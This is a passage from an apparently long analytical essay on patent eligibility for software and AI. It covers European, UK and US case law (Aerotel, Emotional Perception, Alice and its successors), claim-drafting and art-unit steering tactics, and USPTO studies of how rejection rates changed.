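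The disclosure requirement limits how freely applicants can choose a purpose, because an applicant who invents one only to get past the examiner may not have the data to support it. In a 2020 decision (T 161/18), a Board considered a neural network that estimated pressure in the aorta from a blood pressure curve measured elsewhere in the body. The applicant specified only that the training data should cover a broad range of patients, and the Board held that a skilled person couldn't reproduce the invention from this. *Shedding light on the black box* (Kampmann and Maidl, 2026) discusses six appeal decisions on how little an AI application can disclose, including some in which the applicant disclosed far too little.

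### Aerotel and the British disagreement

The English Court of Appeal kept a version of the contribution approach after the EPO had given it up. In Aerotel (2006) it told examiners to follow four steps, which Slaughter and May's *The IP Brief* (2026) lists:

1. Construe the claim, meaning work out what it covers.
2. Identify the actual contribution.
3. Ask whether the contribution falls solely within excluded subject matter.
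4. Check whether the contribution is technical in nature.

Aerotel won because its system for prepaid telephone calls used a new arrangement of equipment with a special exchange. The court also heard Neal Macrossan's appeal, which he lost. He had automated the preparation of the documents needed to form a company, but his system ran on ordinary computers, so the computers were not part of his contribution.

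An applicant could not get past the Aerotel test by mentioning hardware. The test looks a lot like the blunt rule Justice Stevens wanted in Diehr, under which a program had to contribute something beyond the use of a computer. A month after the judgment, the Board in Duns rejected Aerotel as inconsistent with the convention, objecting that the English court had confused whether something is an invention with whether it is new. British examiners kept using Aerotel, so the UK office could refuse a claim as excluded even though it would get past the exclusion in Munich.

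### A song recommender reaches the Supreme Court

Emotional Perception AI, a British startup, applied to patent a system that recommends songs and other media files. A listener who likes one track gets another that should produce a similar emotional response. Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026) describes the central idea as training a neural network to align a file's measurable properties, such as tempo, tone or rhythm, with how people perceive it.

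The network is trained on pairs of songs. People's descriptions of the two songs give a semantic distance, which measures how different the songs feel. The network gives each song coordinates based on measured properties of its sound, and these produce a second distance. Suppose the descriptions put two songs 0.2 apart and the network puts them 0.7 apart. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the 0.7 closer to 0.2, then repeats this with many other pairs. Once trained, the network can place a song nobody has described, using only its sound, and the system sends the listener a file with nearby coordinates. According to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*, the applicant said that its advance was this comparison of pairs during training, and that the structure of the network wasn't new.

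A hearing officer at the UK office refused the application in June 2022. Keltie, a firm of patent attorneys, reports that he thought a neural network and its training were mathematics, but that applying them to file recommendation was specific enough to overcome the objection to mathematical methods. This did not overcome the separate exclusion of computer programs.

The High Court reversed him in November 2023, holding that a neural network was not a computer program. The UK office told examiners to stop raising the program exclusion against neural networks, but had to withdraw this advice when the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in July 2024. The Court of Appeal considered the weights of a network to be a program. It did not consider a better song recommendation a technical result, because whether a song is worth recommending is a matter of taste. All of these decisions applied the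 Aerotel test.

In February 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed the company's appeal. Its official summary, *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), gives the reasons under three issues.

The Court accepted the criticism of Aerotel made in Duns. EPO decisions don't strictly bind British courts, but the Court thought British courts should follow the Enlarged Board's decisions unless convinced that they are wrong or outside the range of reasonable disagreement. It therefore abandoned Aerotel, though this might be disruptive.

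The Court held that a neural network is a program, rejecting the company's argument that "computer" meant a conventional digital computer. It defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data, so that the definition would also cover old analogue machines and future quantum ones. UKIPO notes that this doesn't make every device that handles information a computer. Smoke detectors and old jukeboxes don't count, because people don't use them to perform computations.

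A network's instructions include its weights, its layout and the mathematical function that each artificial neuron applies. The weights count as instructions even though a training process produced them, not a human. They still count if a manufacturer fixes them permanently in a circuit, an extreme case that IPPT's *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General* (2026) highlights in its headnotes, because the hardware is "a mere implementation choice".

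The UK Supreme Court held that a neural network remains a program even when built as a machine, so a drafter couldn't avoid the Court's definition of a program by claiming a chip. This is almost the reverse of Alappat, where the Federal Circuit held that a new program makes a new machine.

But the drafter didn't need to, because the company won on the remaining issue. The claims referred to a database, a communications network and a user's device, all of which are hardware or require it, so the claims were not to a program "as such". The Court called this hurdle very low. Although it had interpreted "program" broadly, it left the exclusion of programs with hardly any effect.

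The drafters of a bar on hazardous AI techniques could copy the Court's definition and leave out the words "as such". If the definition covered what a technique does, whatever equipment it runs on, invoking hardware to get around the bar would be much less useful. The drafters would still have to define which techniques were hazardous, and the case doesn't help with that.

### The filter between the two hurdles

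The Court let the claims through, but told the UK office to apply what G 1/19 calls an "intermediate step". The examiner breaks the claim into features and removes those that don't contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole, such as the repair date in the pump claim. Only the remaining features can support an inventive step.

Whether a feature is technical does not determine whether it is kept. Brabners' *Emotional Perception* sorts features into four groups, because both technical and non-technical features may or may not contribute to solving the problem. An ordinary screen is technical but may contribute nothing, while a piece of mathematics may contribute most of the solution.

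The Court did not apply the step to the song recommender itself but sent the application back to the UK office to do so. Nobody had applied the step in the UK before, and the parties had argued the case under Aerotel. The Court also let British examiners keep Pozzoli, their own method of judging inventive step, in which they identify the inventive concept, list its differences from the prior art and consider whether those differences would have been obvious. Tufty the Cat's *A Supreme Court Fudge* (2026), a British patent attorney's blog post, counts six steps in the resulting procedure.

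Under the UK office's July notice, examiners should raise the exclusion only if a claim involves no technical means. They then go through the claim feature by feature. Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules* criticizes the notice for referring examiners to the EPO's guidelines, which don't bind them, and for giving no British examples, which leaves it unclear how they will identify technical character. The notice may at least improve searches. Examiners had often declined to search the prior art for software claims they considered clearly excluded, and they now have to search for whichever features contribute to technical character.

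### A second refusal

The UK office had already started work on the returned application. D Young & Co's *Navigating the post-Aerotel landscape* describes an examination report from 27 March 2026 in which the examiner applied the filter in two ways, apparently because it was unclear which was right.

The first way was to filter the claim before looking at the prior art. The examiner removed the semantic recommendations, the internal workings of the neural network and the training procedure, reasoning that none of them helped solve a technical problem. That left a processor that could host models, some memory, a communications network and a user device. None of this was inventive compared with an earlier Apple patent application.

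The other method followed COMVIK more closely. The examiner compared the full claim with the Apple application and found differences in the network, its training and the way it identified similar files. The examiner then filtered those differences, and none remained. The examiner found no inventive step by either method, and a further report on 28 May, which GJE's *Emotional Perception* discusses, reached the same conclusion.

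The hardware that had saved the claim in the Supreme Court was now the only part of it left. This is a real example of the generic pump claim, except that the applicant did name a purpose. That purpose was recommending songs, which the examiner didn't regard as technical.

UKIPO's *Hearing diary* lists a video hearing before hearing officer Stephen Brown on 4 August, which attorneys from Marks & Clerk watched. The company argued that its training objective was technical in itself because it brought distances based on human perception together with distances based on measurable properties of the signal. The office asked whether a similar network would also be technical if it learned from court judgments against borrowers and their past applications, then decided who should get a loan.

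Either answer was awkward for the company. If it said yes, it would be claiming that a loan officer's work becomes technical when a neural network does it. If it said no, the training objective wasn't technical in itself, and the company would have to rely on the audio, images and video that the claims covered. That might have been the better argument, since signal processing has long counted as technical, but Marks & Clerk say the company relied on it less.

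The company also argued that the trained network was a specific technical implementation that improved how the computer worked internally. The Supreme Court had just held that a neural network is an abstract entity, which made this argument hard to sustain.

Marks & Clerk also suggest a safer way to present the invention. Describing it as a way to recommend similar music may lead the office to filter out the training along with the recommendations. It might be better to argue that the training produces more accurate representations of a file's physical properties, which a system can then use to make predictions about audio or images. The network and the training would stay the same. This is the third kind of recasting, a change to the stated problem, and attorneys were proposing it within a day of watching the hearing. It might not have worked at that stage, since the examiner, according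 to D Young & Co, had found nothing in the specification to support an amendment that would overcome the objection.

On 1 October 2026 the office refused the application for lack of inventive step, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit regarding the patentability of AI*. The next day, World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'* (2026) reported that the company's lawyer had accused the office of "archaic thinking". The hearing officer maintained that his reasoning followed the Supreme Court's.

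The office had argued in the Supreme Court that Aerotel and the EPO's approach lead to the same results. The Court thought this could not be proved and was in any case a poor reason to keep the wrong test. The song recommender failed under both tests, which fits the office's argument. But it is only one application, and examiners were always likely to find its purpose non-technical, so it is weak evidence about machine-learning claims for engines or medical scans.

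Another early decision suggests that which features the filter removes can depend on who applies it. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) describes an application by FLIR Belgium in which the examiner removed most of the claim's features as presentations of information. The applicant asked for a hearing, and a hearing officer who had not worked on the application disagreed with the examiner about which features to remove.

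## 2010–2019: The Alice decision and the drafting that followed

American courts also came to give ordinary hardware almost no weight, but they do this when deciding whether a claim is eligible at all. After State Street in 1998, nearly any calculation with a useful result could get past the exclusion. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this in three decisions between 2010 and 2014.

*Bilski v. Kappos* (2010) was about whether to grant a patent on a method of hedging, in which a commodity supplier balances price risks by making one set of trades with consumers and an offsetting set with other market participants. The Federal Circuit had refused the patent under a new test, which required a process to use a particular machine or transform something. The Supreme Court thought this test was a useful clue but shouldn't be the only one. All nine justices still agreed that hedging was an abstract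 idea, because it is a basic economic practice.

In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the patent covered measuring the breakdown products of a drug in a patient's blood to set the dose. Doctors already knew how to take the measurement, and the link between the level of those products and the drug's effects was a law of nature. The Court held that the patent added little more than an instruction to apply that law, and it set out two steps for deciding such cases.

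Fish & Richardson, the law firm that represented Mayo, takes credit for the two-step test in a marketing brochure, *Patenting Software*. The firm expected the Court to extend the test to abstract ideas, as it did in *Alice*, so after the *Mayo* decision it started writing its clients' software patent applications with the test in mind.

### Shadow accounts on an ordinary computer

When two parties agree to exchange money, one may pay and then find that the other can't. Alice Corporation had patents on reducing this settlement risk by putting a computer between the parties. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reprints the full opinion in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), which quotes claim 33. In that claim, a "supervisory institution" keeps a shadow record of each party's account, gets the real balance at the start of the day, and adjusts the shadow record after each trade.

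Suppose a party starts the day with $10 million and agrees to pay out $6 million and later another $5 million. The intermediary allows the first trade, which leaves $4 million in the shadow record, and blocks the second. At the end of the day it instructs the real banks to make the $6 million payment, which is irrevocable.

The patents claimed this scheme as a method, as a computer system, and as a storage medium holding the program (a Beauregard claim). When the Federal Circuit heard the case in 2013, seven of its ten judges thought the method and medium claims were ineligible. The court split five to five on the system claims because two of those seven would have allowed a machine programmed to carry out the method.

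The Supreme Court unanimously refused all the claims. The Alice test has two steps:

1. Is the claim directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea?
2. If so, do its other elements, separately or in combination, add an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than a patent on the idea itself?

At step one, the Court compared settlement through a middleman with hedging, since both are long-standing economic practices. Alice's lawyers argued that the exclusion covered only truths that exist apart from human action, such as mathematical formulas. The Court answered that hedging isn't such a truth either. It declined to define "abstract idea" any further, so lower courts had to compare the claims before them with those in earlier cases.

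At step two, the Court looked at what the computer did, which was to keep records, obtain data, adjust balances and issue instructions. Computers had done all of this for decades. The system claims listed a "data processing system" with a "communications controller" and a "data storage unit", but nearly every computer has those. The Court accepted that a computer is a physical machine but thought this was beside the point, because otherwise an applicant could patent any principle of the physical or social sciences by claiming a computer configured to apply it. The Court repeated its warning from Flook about the draftsman's art, which it now had a way to enforce.

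Alice therefore shut down two of the four ways of recasting a claim, changing the category and adding generic hardware.

But the Court also remarked that Alice's method didn't improve the computer itself or any other technology. It said the rubber-curing process in Diehr was eligible because it improved an industrial process, not because it used a computer. Drafters took these remarks as a guide to what they should write. *Software Patentability 2017* (2017), from PLI, a training organization for lawyers, says the trick is to present the invention as a technological solution to a technological problem, which is similar to what EPO examiners look for.

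### What the Federal Circuit let through

For about a year and a half, drafters had only one favorable Federal Circuit decision to copy from. In May 2016, IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit says software patent claims not abstract, are patent eligible* (2016) reported the court's second decision finding software claims eligible because they were not abstract.

The earlier decision was the Federal Circuit's *DDR Holdings, LLC v. Hotels.com, L.P.* (2014). Clicking on an advertisement normally takes a visitor to the merchant's site, so the website hosting the advertisement loses the visitor. In claim 19, a third company's server stores the logos, colors and other visible features of many host websites. When a visitor clicks on an advertisement, the server identifies the host page, retrieves its stored features and builds a page that shows the merchant's product in the host's style.

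The majority accepted that keeping customers is a business problem, but held that the solution was "necessarily rooted in computer technology". The deciding feature was that the system overrode what a hyperlink normally does. The lesson for drafters was to name a problem that arises only on computers or networks, then say how the invention departs from their normal behavior. Being new to the internet was not enough. A few weeks earlier the court had rejected a patent on showing people an advertisement in exchange for free media, although the owner said nobody had done it online before.

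Judge Mayer dissented. According to the law firm McKool Smith, he thought the solution was entrepreneurial and the claims far too broad for the technology disclosed. He also pointed out that warehouse stores already let other companies run kiosks inside them. The majority replied that walking up to a kiosk doesn't instantly transport a customer out of the building. The difference is real, but I wouldn't rest much on it, and *DDR* is probably the weakest of the decisions in the patent owners' favor.

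The Federal Circuit's *Enfish, LLC v. Microsoft Corp.* (2016) was more clearly about computing. A conventional database has a separate table for each kind of thing, such as documents or people. Enfish's database put everything in one table whose rows could define its columns, so a user could add a new kind of information by adding a row, without redesigning the database. Claim 17 covered a data storage system with "means for configuring" memory as such a table and "means for indexing" the data.

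The court asked whether the claims focused on a specific improvement in what computers can do or on a process that merely used computers as a tool. It found a specific improvement, so it stopped at step one. The invention ran on a general-purpose computer and the claims didn't define it by any physical parts, but neither fact counted against it. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the court also relied on passages in the specification that praised the table over earlier databases. So drafters learned to use the specification to describe the old technology, its faults and the benefits of the new design.

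In the Federal Circuit's *McRo, Inc. v. Bandai Namco Games America*, decided four months later, the claim was for a method of animating the lips and faces of three-dimensional characters. An animator starts with a neutral face and several models of it making different sounds. Each model has a set of "deltas", which record how far each point on the face moves from its neutral position. The animator gives each model a weight, usually between 0 and 1, and the computer adds up the results:

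position of a point = neutral position + (weight 1 × delta 1) + (weight 2 × delta 2) + …

If a point on the lower lip drops 10 millimeters for "ah" and 2 for "ee", weights of 0.5 and 0.25 lower it by 5.5 millimeters. Animators chose the weights by hand at key moments, and computers filled in the frames between. McRO's claim replaced the animator's judgment with rules that set the weights based on the sequence and timing of the sounds.

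The animation method used mathematics to produce more numbers, which had made the claim in Flook ineligible. The court found this method eligible mainly because its rules took a specific form. They left other ways of automating animation free, and the court found that they did something animators had not been doing. A drafter claiming automation should therefore specify the rules the computer follows, and preferably show that people didn't already follow them.

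### A long claim that failed and a short one that nearly passed

A claim could be detailed and still be ineligible, as *Electric Power Group v. Alstom* (2016) showed. The case concerned several patents on monitoring power grids, and the representative claim ran to several hundred words. It covered receiving time-stamped measurements from distant points on a grid, combining them with other data, detecting signs of instability in real time, displaying the results, and calculating a composite indicator of the grid's reliability.

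The Federal Circuit reduced the claim to collecting information, analyzing it and displaying the results. Most of the claim's wording specified which information to use, and the court held that choosing information by its content or source doesn't make the process any less abstract. The claim didn't describe a new way of measuring or analyzing anything, and it didn't require any action on the grid. Monitoring a power grid would probably have counted as a technical purpose under European practice, but the American court focused on how the system achieved its result, so drafters needed to describe the mechanism in detail.

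*Berkheimer v. HP* (2018) concerned an archive that breaks documents into parts, tags the parts and compares them with those already stored. According to the specification, this avoids storing the same text or image many times and lets one edit update every document containing it. Claim 1 included neither benefit, and the Federal Circuit held it ineligible. Claim 4 added a few words about storing a part "without substantial redundancy", and a few other dependent claims added the ability to update multiple documents with one edit.

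The court held that whether the features in those dependent claims were conventional was a question of fact, which the trial judge should not have decided without a trial. It did not hold the claims eligible, but the ruling still helped patent owners a lot, because a factual dispute makes it harder for a defendant to end a case early. Two months later, the USPTO told examiners that they needed evidence before calling a feature conventional.

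Drafters responded by describing in the specification what was unconventional about an invention and repeating it in the claims. This approach is weak because the applicant writes the specification, including its account of existing technology, and has an incentive to make that technology sound bad.

All these claims were written before Alice, so none of them was a response to it. Later drafters used them as models.

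### The same idea before and after

This made-up example is loosely based on the archive in Berkheimer. The claim on the left would probably fail the Alice test. The redraft states a technical problem (too many disk reads), a mechanism and an improvement to the computer.

| Original | Redraft |
|---|---|
| A method of managing data, comprising: | A method of reducing disk reads in a server that keeps an index of stored blocks on disk, comprising: |
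| receiving a file at a server; | dividing an incoming file into blocks and computing a fingerprint for each block; |
| comparing the file with stored files; | checking the fingerprint against an array of bits in working memory, where the server has set several bits for each stored block; |
| identifying any content the server already holds; and | if any bit for the fingerprint is unset, storing the block without reading the index, and setting its bits; and |
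| storing only the new content. | if every bit is set, reading the index and storing a pointer if the block is there, or the block itself if it is not. |

An unset bit proves that the block is new, because storing it earlier would have set all its bits. The reverse isn't true, since other blocks may have set the same bits by chance, so the server still has to check the index in those cases. Suppose 1,000 blocks arrive, 900 of them are new, and the array gives a false alarm for 1% of the new ones. The server reads the index 109 times instead of 1,000. (Engineers have used such arrays for decades, so today the redraft would probably fail for obviousness. The example is only about eligibility.)

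The original claim covers every way of avoiding duplicates. Apart from the server, a clerk with a filing cabinet could follow its steps. A competitor could avoid the redraft by keeping the whole index in memory, or by storing everything and removing the duplicates overnight. But the redraft still covers the server in any field of use, whether the files are medical scans, songs or loan applications.

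European applicants more often narrow their claims by naming a purpose, whereas this redraft narrows the claim by naming a mechanism. How much protection the applicant loses depends on the invention. If there are many ways to get the same result, competitors will use another one. If only one mechanism works well, the applicant loses very little. An applicant whose hazardous AI technique depended on one training step would therefore lose very little by claiming only that step, and the claim need not mention what the trained system could do.

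The later history of the model cases suggests that the loss of scope can be serious. Enfish won on eligibility, but Microsoft didn't infringe claim 17 because its software indexed data differently from the three-step procedure in the specification. That result came from the claim's "means for" wording, which Alappat's claim also used, and had little to do with eligibility. McRO's loss is more relevant. Mondaq's *No Bones About It* reports that the Federal Circuit upheld a finding of non-infringement in 2020, and that under the court's reading, the claim didn't cover animation with virtual "bones". The language about weights that had helped make the claim specific also let the game developers avoid infringing it.

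Claims in general became longer. Glaser and Gvoth, two patent attorneys, counted words in issued patents for IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice*. The first independent claim averaged roughly 250 words from 2010 to 2014, then grew by about 8.5% between 2015 and 2016 and another 16% the year after. They took this as a sign of narrower patents, which it may be, but the average would also rise if examiners stopped allowing short claims. One attorney commented that experienced drafters try to make long amendments that change the scope as little as possible.

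### Steering applications away from the business-method examiners

Applicants could also try to choose which examiners applied the test. The USPTO divides its examiners into art units, each handling one technical area. Until October 2020, staff or contractors read each new application and gave it a primary code from the office's own classification system, and that code determined the art unit. Young and Michaelis (2021), in *6 Ways To Guide Applications Under New Patent Classification*, note that applicants normally couldn't challenge the code. They could still influence it through what they wrote in the application.

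Class 705 was the code to avoid. It covered data processing for finance, business practice, management and pricing, and applications assigned to it usually went to the business-method art units in Technology Center 3600. In 2016, a firm selling patent analytics reported in IPWatchdog's *Avoiding Alice Rejections with Predictive Analytics* that class 705 accounted for nearly half of the applications with Alice rejections. The firm also found that the words "loan" and "auction" were strongly associated with the class, and suggested changing such words to improve an applicant's odds.

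Other practitioners gave similar advice:

- Leave out "business", "commerce" and "marketing" altogether.
- Use technical language in the title, the abstract and the first claim. Glaser and Gvoth's examples of useful terms include "data structures" and, as it happens, "artificial intelligence".
- Put a hardware claim first and the pure software claims after it, a tactic described by attorneys at Harness IP (2017).
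- Look up the allowance rates of the likely art units before filing, and change the key terms if the numbers are bad. Young and Michaelis suggest moving from a software application to an improvement in a device, such as better position detection.

In 2020, IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* demonstrated the idea with a LexisNexis tool that predicts the art unit from the text of a claim. A claim to charging an electric car wirelessly was likely to go to units that allowed about 81% of applications. Adding the step "billing an account of the user for the power received" changed the prediction to the business-method units. The extra step narrows the claim, which ought to help the applicant, and leaves the charging equipment unchanged.

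Nearly all these figures come from businesses with something to sell. The analytics firm sold predictions, LexisNexis sold the tool, and law firms use their allowance rates to attract clients. The charging results are also forecasts, which the article does not compare with what happened to real applications. Some art units were almost certainly much harder than others, but that doesn't show how often rewording an application moved it to a different one.

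Practitioners disagreed about this too. The Harness attorneys had seen no significant increase in steering after Alice, and said people had done it before to find shorter queues or friendlier examiners. One commenter on Glaser and Gvoth's article reported having had no applications sent to Technology Center 3600 since the decision. Mark Nowotarski, who specializes in business-method patents, found that several big banks had almost stopped filing business-method applications. He saw no matching rise in their filings elsewhere, so he concluded that they had given up on those inventions rather than redrafted them. He also checked the applications of a credit card company whose chief patent counsel was confident that its lawyers knew how to avoid the business-method units, and found that the applications were still going to those units.

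Under the current procedure in the USPTO's *Routing and Docketing of Applications* (2022), software assigns each application to an examiner using codes from the newer classification system shared with the EPO. An examiner who thinks the codes are wrong can challenge them with an explanation, and the system may then reassign the application if the examiner hasn't completed a first review. This is a decent check on blatant mislabeling, but it works less well when an application belongs in two categories, as a payment system with a new database might.

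Glaser and Gvoth worried that steering would encourage drafters to hide an invention's true purpose. That would be a bigger problem for a bar on hazardous AI techniques, because an examiner has to recognize a hazard before refusing it.

### The 2019 guidance and "practical application"

By 2018, more than 8,500 USPTO examiners and administrative judges were trying to apply Alice consistently. They compared each claim with a growing list of decisions in which courts had found similar subject matter abstract in some cases and not in others. In January 2019, the office replaced this method with the *2019 Revised Patent Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance*, published in the Federal Register.

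The guidance divides step one of the Alice test into two questions. The first is whether the claim recites an abstract idea. Examiners now look for three kinds: mathematical concepts, certain methods of organizing human activity, and mental processes. A claim that recites none of them normally passes. An examiner who wants to treat anything else as an abstract idea needs approval from the director of the technology center.

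If the claim does recite an abstract idea, the examiner asks whether the claim as a whole integrates that idea into a practical application. A claim can do this by improving a computer or another technology, by using the idea with a particular machine that is integral to the claim, or by transforming an article. Adding a generic computer, a named field of use, or a trivial step such as routine data gathering is still not enough. A claim that fails this test can still pass at step two if its additional elements are unconventional.

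Examiners must now count conventional elements when they look for a practical application, and they consider whether an element is well known only if they reach step two. This favors drafters, because an old machine, such as Diehr's rubber press, can help save a claim if it does something meaningful in combination with the idea.

Under this guidance, the original data-management claim probably recites a mental process, since a person could compare files and set aside the duplicates, and the server is just a tool. The redraft recites some mathematics to compute fingerprints, but the claim as a whole reduces disk reads, so it should pass. An examiner could find it eligible without deciding whether arrays of bits were conventional, although that would still matter for obviousness.

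In April 2019, in a case about some of the patent office's earlier examples, the Federal Circuit said that such guidance did not bind it. An applicant could therefore follow the 2019 instructions, get a patent, and still lose it in court under Alice.

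## 2014–2020: What patent office data show about applicants' responses

The USPTO's records are a better guide than attorneys' advice to how applicants actually responded to Alice, because researchers can count outcomes across millions of office actions, the letters in which examiners allow an application or reject it and explain why. Rejections for ineligible subject matter rose sharply after the decision and later fell in some fields. It is much harder to tell whether they fell because applicants recast their claims.

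### What examiners did with applications written before Alice

*Adjusting to Alice* (2020), by the USPTO economists Toole and Pairolero, looked at about a million first office actions on applications filed before the decision. The applicants had drafted their claims without knowing about the Alice test, so a change in the rejection rate should reflect the examiners' behavior and not the drafting. The study compared 33 technology classes that had come up in court cases about abstract ideas with 382 classes that hadn't come up in any eligibility case the office tracked.

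Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. It attributes the gap between the two changes to the event, assuming the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. In the affected classes, the share of first actions with an eligibility rejection rose 7.23 percentage points, from 21.11% to 28.34%. In the other classes, it rose 0.76 points, from 5.42% to 6.18%. The gap is 6.47 points, or 4.66 after adjusting for the month, the technology, the individual examiner and the breadth of the claims. A month-by-month version of the model estimates the relative increase at 31% by December 2015.

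Examiners also disagreed with each other more. Toole and Pairolero measured the variance in the rates at which examiners within a technology class rejected applications as ineligible, and found that it had grown by 26% by December 2015. Higher variance makes outcomes harder for applicants to predict. Two examiners who reject 5% and 45% of applications have the same average as two who reject 20% and 30%, but the result depends much more on which of them gets the application.

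Their most interesting result for drafters is that Alice increased eligibility rejections more for applications with abstractly worded claims. They scored how abstract the language of each application's claims was. In the affected classes, one standard deviation more abstract language added a further 1.7 percentage points to the chance of an eligibility rejection. The length of the claims mattered less. An extra 100 words in the shortest independent claim went with a fall of only about 0.7 points, so padding a claim probably doesn't help much. But these are comparisons between different inventions. Abstract language may be a sign of an abstract invention, in which case rewording the claim wouldn't have helped.

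The economists used the same approach for the two later changes in the office's instructions, again limited to applications filed before each change. The 2018 memo, which required evidence that a feature was conventional, lowered the chance of an eligibility rejection by 1.6 percentage points and had no distinguishable effect on disagreement between examiners. The 2019 guidance lowered that chance by 11.6 percentage points. Within about a year, the rejection rate in the affected classes had fallen by 25% relative to other classes, and disagreement by 44%.

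The rejection rate fell by a quarter without any applicant filing a better-drafted application, so falling rejections after 2019 are not by themselves evidence that applicants recast their claims.

### Comparing old applications with new ones

Kesan and Wang also tried to measure how applicants responded. They used data on 4.48 million office actions from 2012 to 2016, in which rejections citing Alice rose from 4,460 in 2014 to 30,558 in 2016. They compared software, business methods and bioinformatics (the computer analysis of biological data such as DNA sequences) with a control group of manufacturing devices, including machine tools and hand tools, where eligibility rejections are rare.

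Office actions issued after Alice were divided into two groups, according to whether the applicant had filed before or after the decision. Outcomes in the first group mostly show how examiners reacted, while those in the second also show how applicants adapted. A difference between the groups might therefore be a sign that applicants learned from the decision.

The table shows how much the odds of an eligibility rejection rose after Alice, relative to manufacturing. The figures are converted from Kesan and Wang's coefficients, and 1 means no relative change. If examiners had previously rejected 10% of applications (odds of 1 to 9), multiplying the odds by 4.6 would raise the share rejected to about 34%.

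| Field | Filed before Alice, examined after | Filed after Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Bioinformatics | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Business methods, overall | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Business methods: finance | 52 | 29 |
| Business methods: e-commerce | 21 | 12 |
| Software, overall | 0.8 | 0.9 |

(Neither software figure differs from 1 at the usual 5% level of significance.)

Kesan and Wang conclude that business-method applicants in general learned to avoid eligibility rejections, but that applicants in finance and e-commerce did not. The percentages for final decisions (allowances or final rejections) look similar. Before Alice, 8.5% of final decisions on business methods included an eligibility rejection. The figure rose to 45.4% for applications already on file when Alice was decided, then fell to 14.1% for later ones. In bioinformatics, it rose from 17.9% to 72.4% for applications already on file and was 72.8%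 for later ones.

The bioinformatics applicants seem to have changed their applications too, but without much success, possibly because they had to avoid two exclusions. A method that infers a disease from a gene sequence can be rejected as an abstract idea or as a law of nature, and describing a better computer only helps with the first. Kesan and Wang cite later figures from two patent attorneys, Kate Gaudry and Samuel Hayim, which suggest that by 2018 allowance rates in one of the main bioinformatics art units had returned to their earlier level.

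The data show no clear effect of Alice on software as a whole, which is surprising given how much attorneys wrote about it. Examiners were already issuing eligibility rejections in roughly 12% of software office actions in 2012, and the rate was about the same in 2016 after a dip in 2013. Kesan and Wang suggest that rejections may have increased earlier, perhaps after Bilski in 2010.

### Why the business-method result is weaker than it looks

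In this study, "business methods" means everything in Technology Center 3600, which also handles vehicles and building construction. Finance and e-commerce are the areas most like Alice's patents. According to the appendix to Kesan and Wang's paper, they accounted for 33% of the center's post-Alice office actions on older applications, but only 7% of those on newer ones.

That shift away from finance and e-commerce applications could produce most of the apparent learning. Suppose examiners reject 60% of those applications as ineligible and 5% of all others, and applicants don't change how they draft. If finance and e-commerce fall from 33% of applications to 7%, the overall rejection rate falls from 23% to 9%.

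Another problem is the comparison with manufacturing, where eligibility rejections were so rare (under 1% of office actions) that a handful more makes a large difference to the odds. Those odds rose by about 80% for applications filed after Alice, which pushes the business-method figure in the table to less than 1. The odds for business-method applications filed after Alice still rose by roughly a quarter compared with earlier ones in the same field. Kesan and Wang also acknowledge that they can't prove the fields were on parallel trends before the decision.

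The finance and e-commerce rows may be better evidence of learning because they compare more similar applications. The odds for newer applications were a little over half those for older ones, though still far above the level before Alice. But e-commerce applications for health care showed little improvement, with the odds rising 33-fold for older applications and 30-fold for newer ones.

Kesan and Wang report that applicants filed less in all three fields, and read this as a retreat from patents. Monthly filings fell by 8.6% in business methods and 9.9% in software, but they fell by 10.6% across all technologies, so neither field did worse than average. Kesan and Wang also report much larger drops from a different dataset, including 38% for business methods and 79% for e-commerce, but they acknowledge in footnotes that this dataset may understate recent filings because of delays in examination.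 It consists of office actions up to the end of 2016, and the average wait for a first action was about 18 months, so it probably omits many applications filed in the first half of 2015.

### Which art units were hardest

The contrast between finance and the rest of Technology Center 3600 supports the attorneys' advice to avoid the business-method examiners. Business-method applicants also did worse on appeal. In another study that Kesan and Wang cite, Hayim and Gaudry examined 500 decisions by the patent office's appeal board in the two years after Alice. The board fully upheld 80% of eligibility rejections from the business-method units, compared with 55% to 66% from the three technology centers that handle software.

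But the business-method units also received the applications most like Alice's, so moving an application elsewhere might not have changed its outcome.

If steering was common, some finance and e-commerce applications should have gone to other units and raised the rate of eligibility rejections there. The data show a weak sign of this. In the computer-network units, 18% of post-Alice office actions on older applications included an eligibility rejection, compared with 26.5% on newer ones. In cryptography and security, the share rose from 18% to about 24%. These increases could have come from business applications described as network or security inventions, or from examiners in those units becoming stricter. Kesan and Wang didn't test either explanation.

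### AI applications

Whalen and Zingg, in *Innovating under Uncertainty*, studied class 706, the USPTO's old classification for artificial intelligence. They had detailed rejection data on 5,806 applications filed between 2008 and 2016. In most filing years, about 80% of the applications that received an initial eligibility rejection eventually became patents, but only 40% of those filed in 2014 did. The grant rate for later applications soon returned to its earlier level. The chance of getting an eligibility rejection didn't change significantly over the period.

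Whalen and Zingg also built an index of uncertainty from the rates of initial rejections, final rejections, abandoned applications, and disallowed claims. The index rose after Alice but stayed below its level in the early 2000s, and it fell again in 2016. They conclude that applicants adapted to the new standard quickly and that critics had perhaps exaggerated the damage.

The 2014 dip is strange, though, because the grant rate also dropped sharply for applications filed that year that never received an eligibility rejection, which Alice doesn't obviously explain. Many applications filed in 2013 must also have reached an examiner after the decision, yet their grant rate seems to have held up. The study also leaves out applications that were still pending. If the difficult ones from 2015 and 2016 took longest to resolve, this would make the recovery look stronger than it was.

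Kesan and Wang also found no rise in eligibility rejections relative to manufacturing in the two AI art units they examined. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that Alice didn't keep AI applicants from getting patents for long. But Class 706 covers AI as a computing technique, and an application that used a neural network to price loans would probably have been classified under finance, where the figures are much worse.

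### Did applicants redraft the same inventions?

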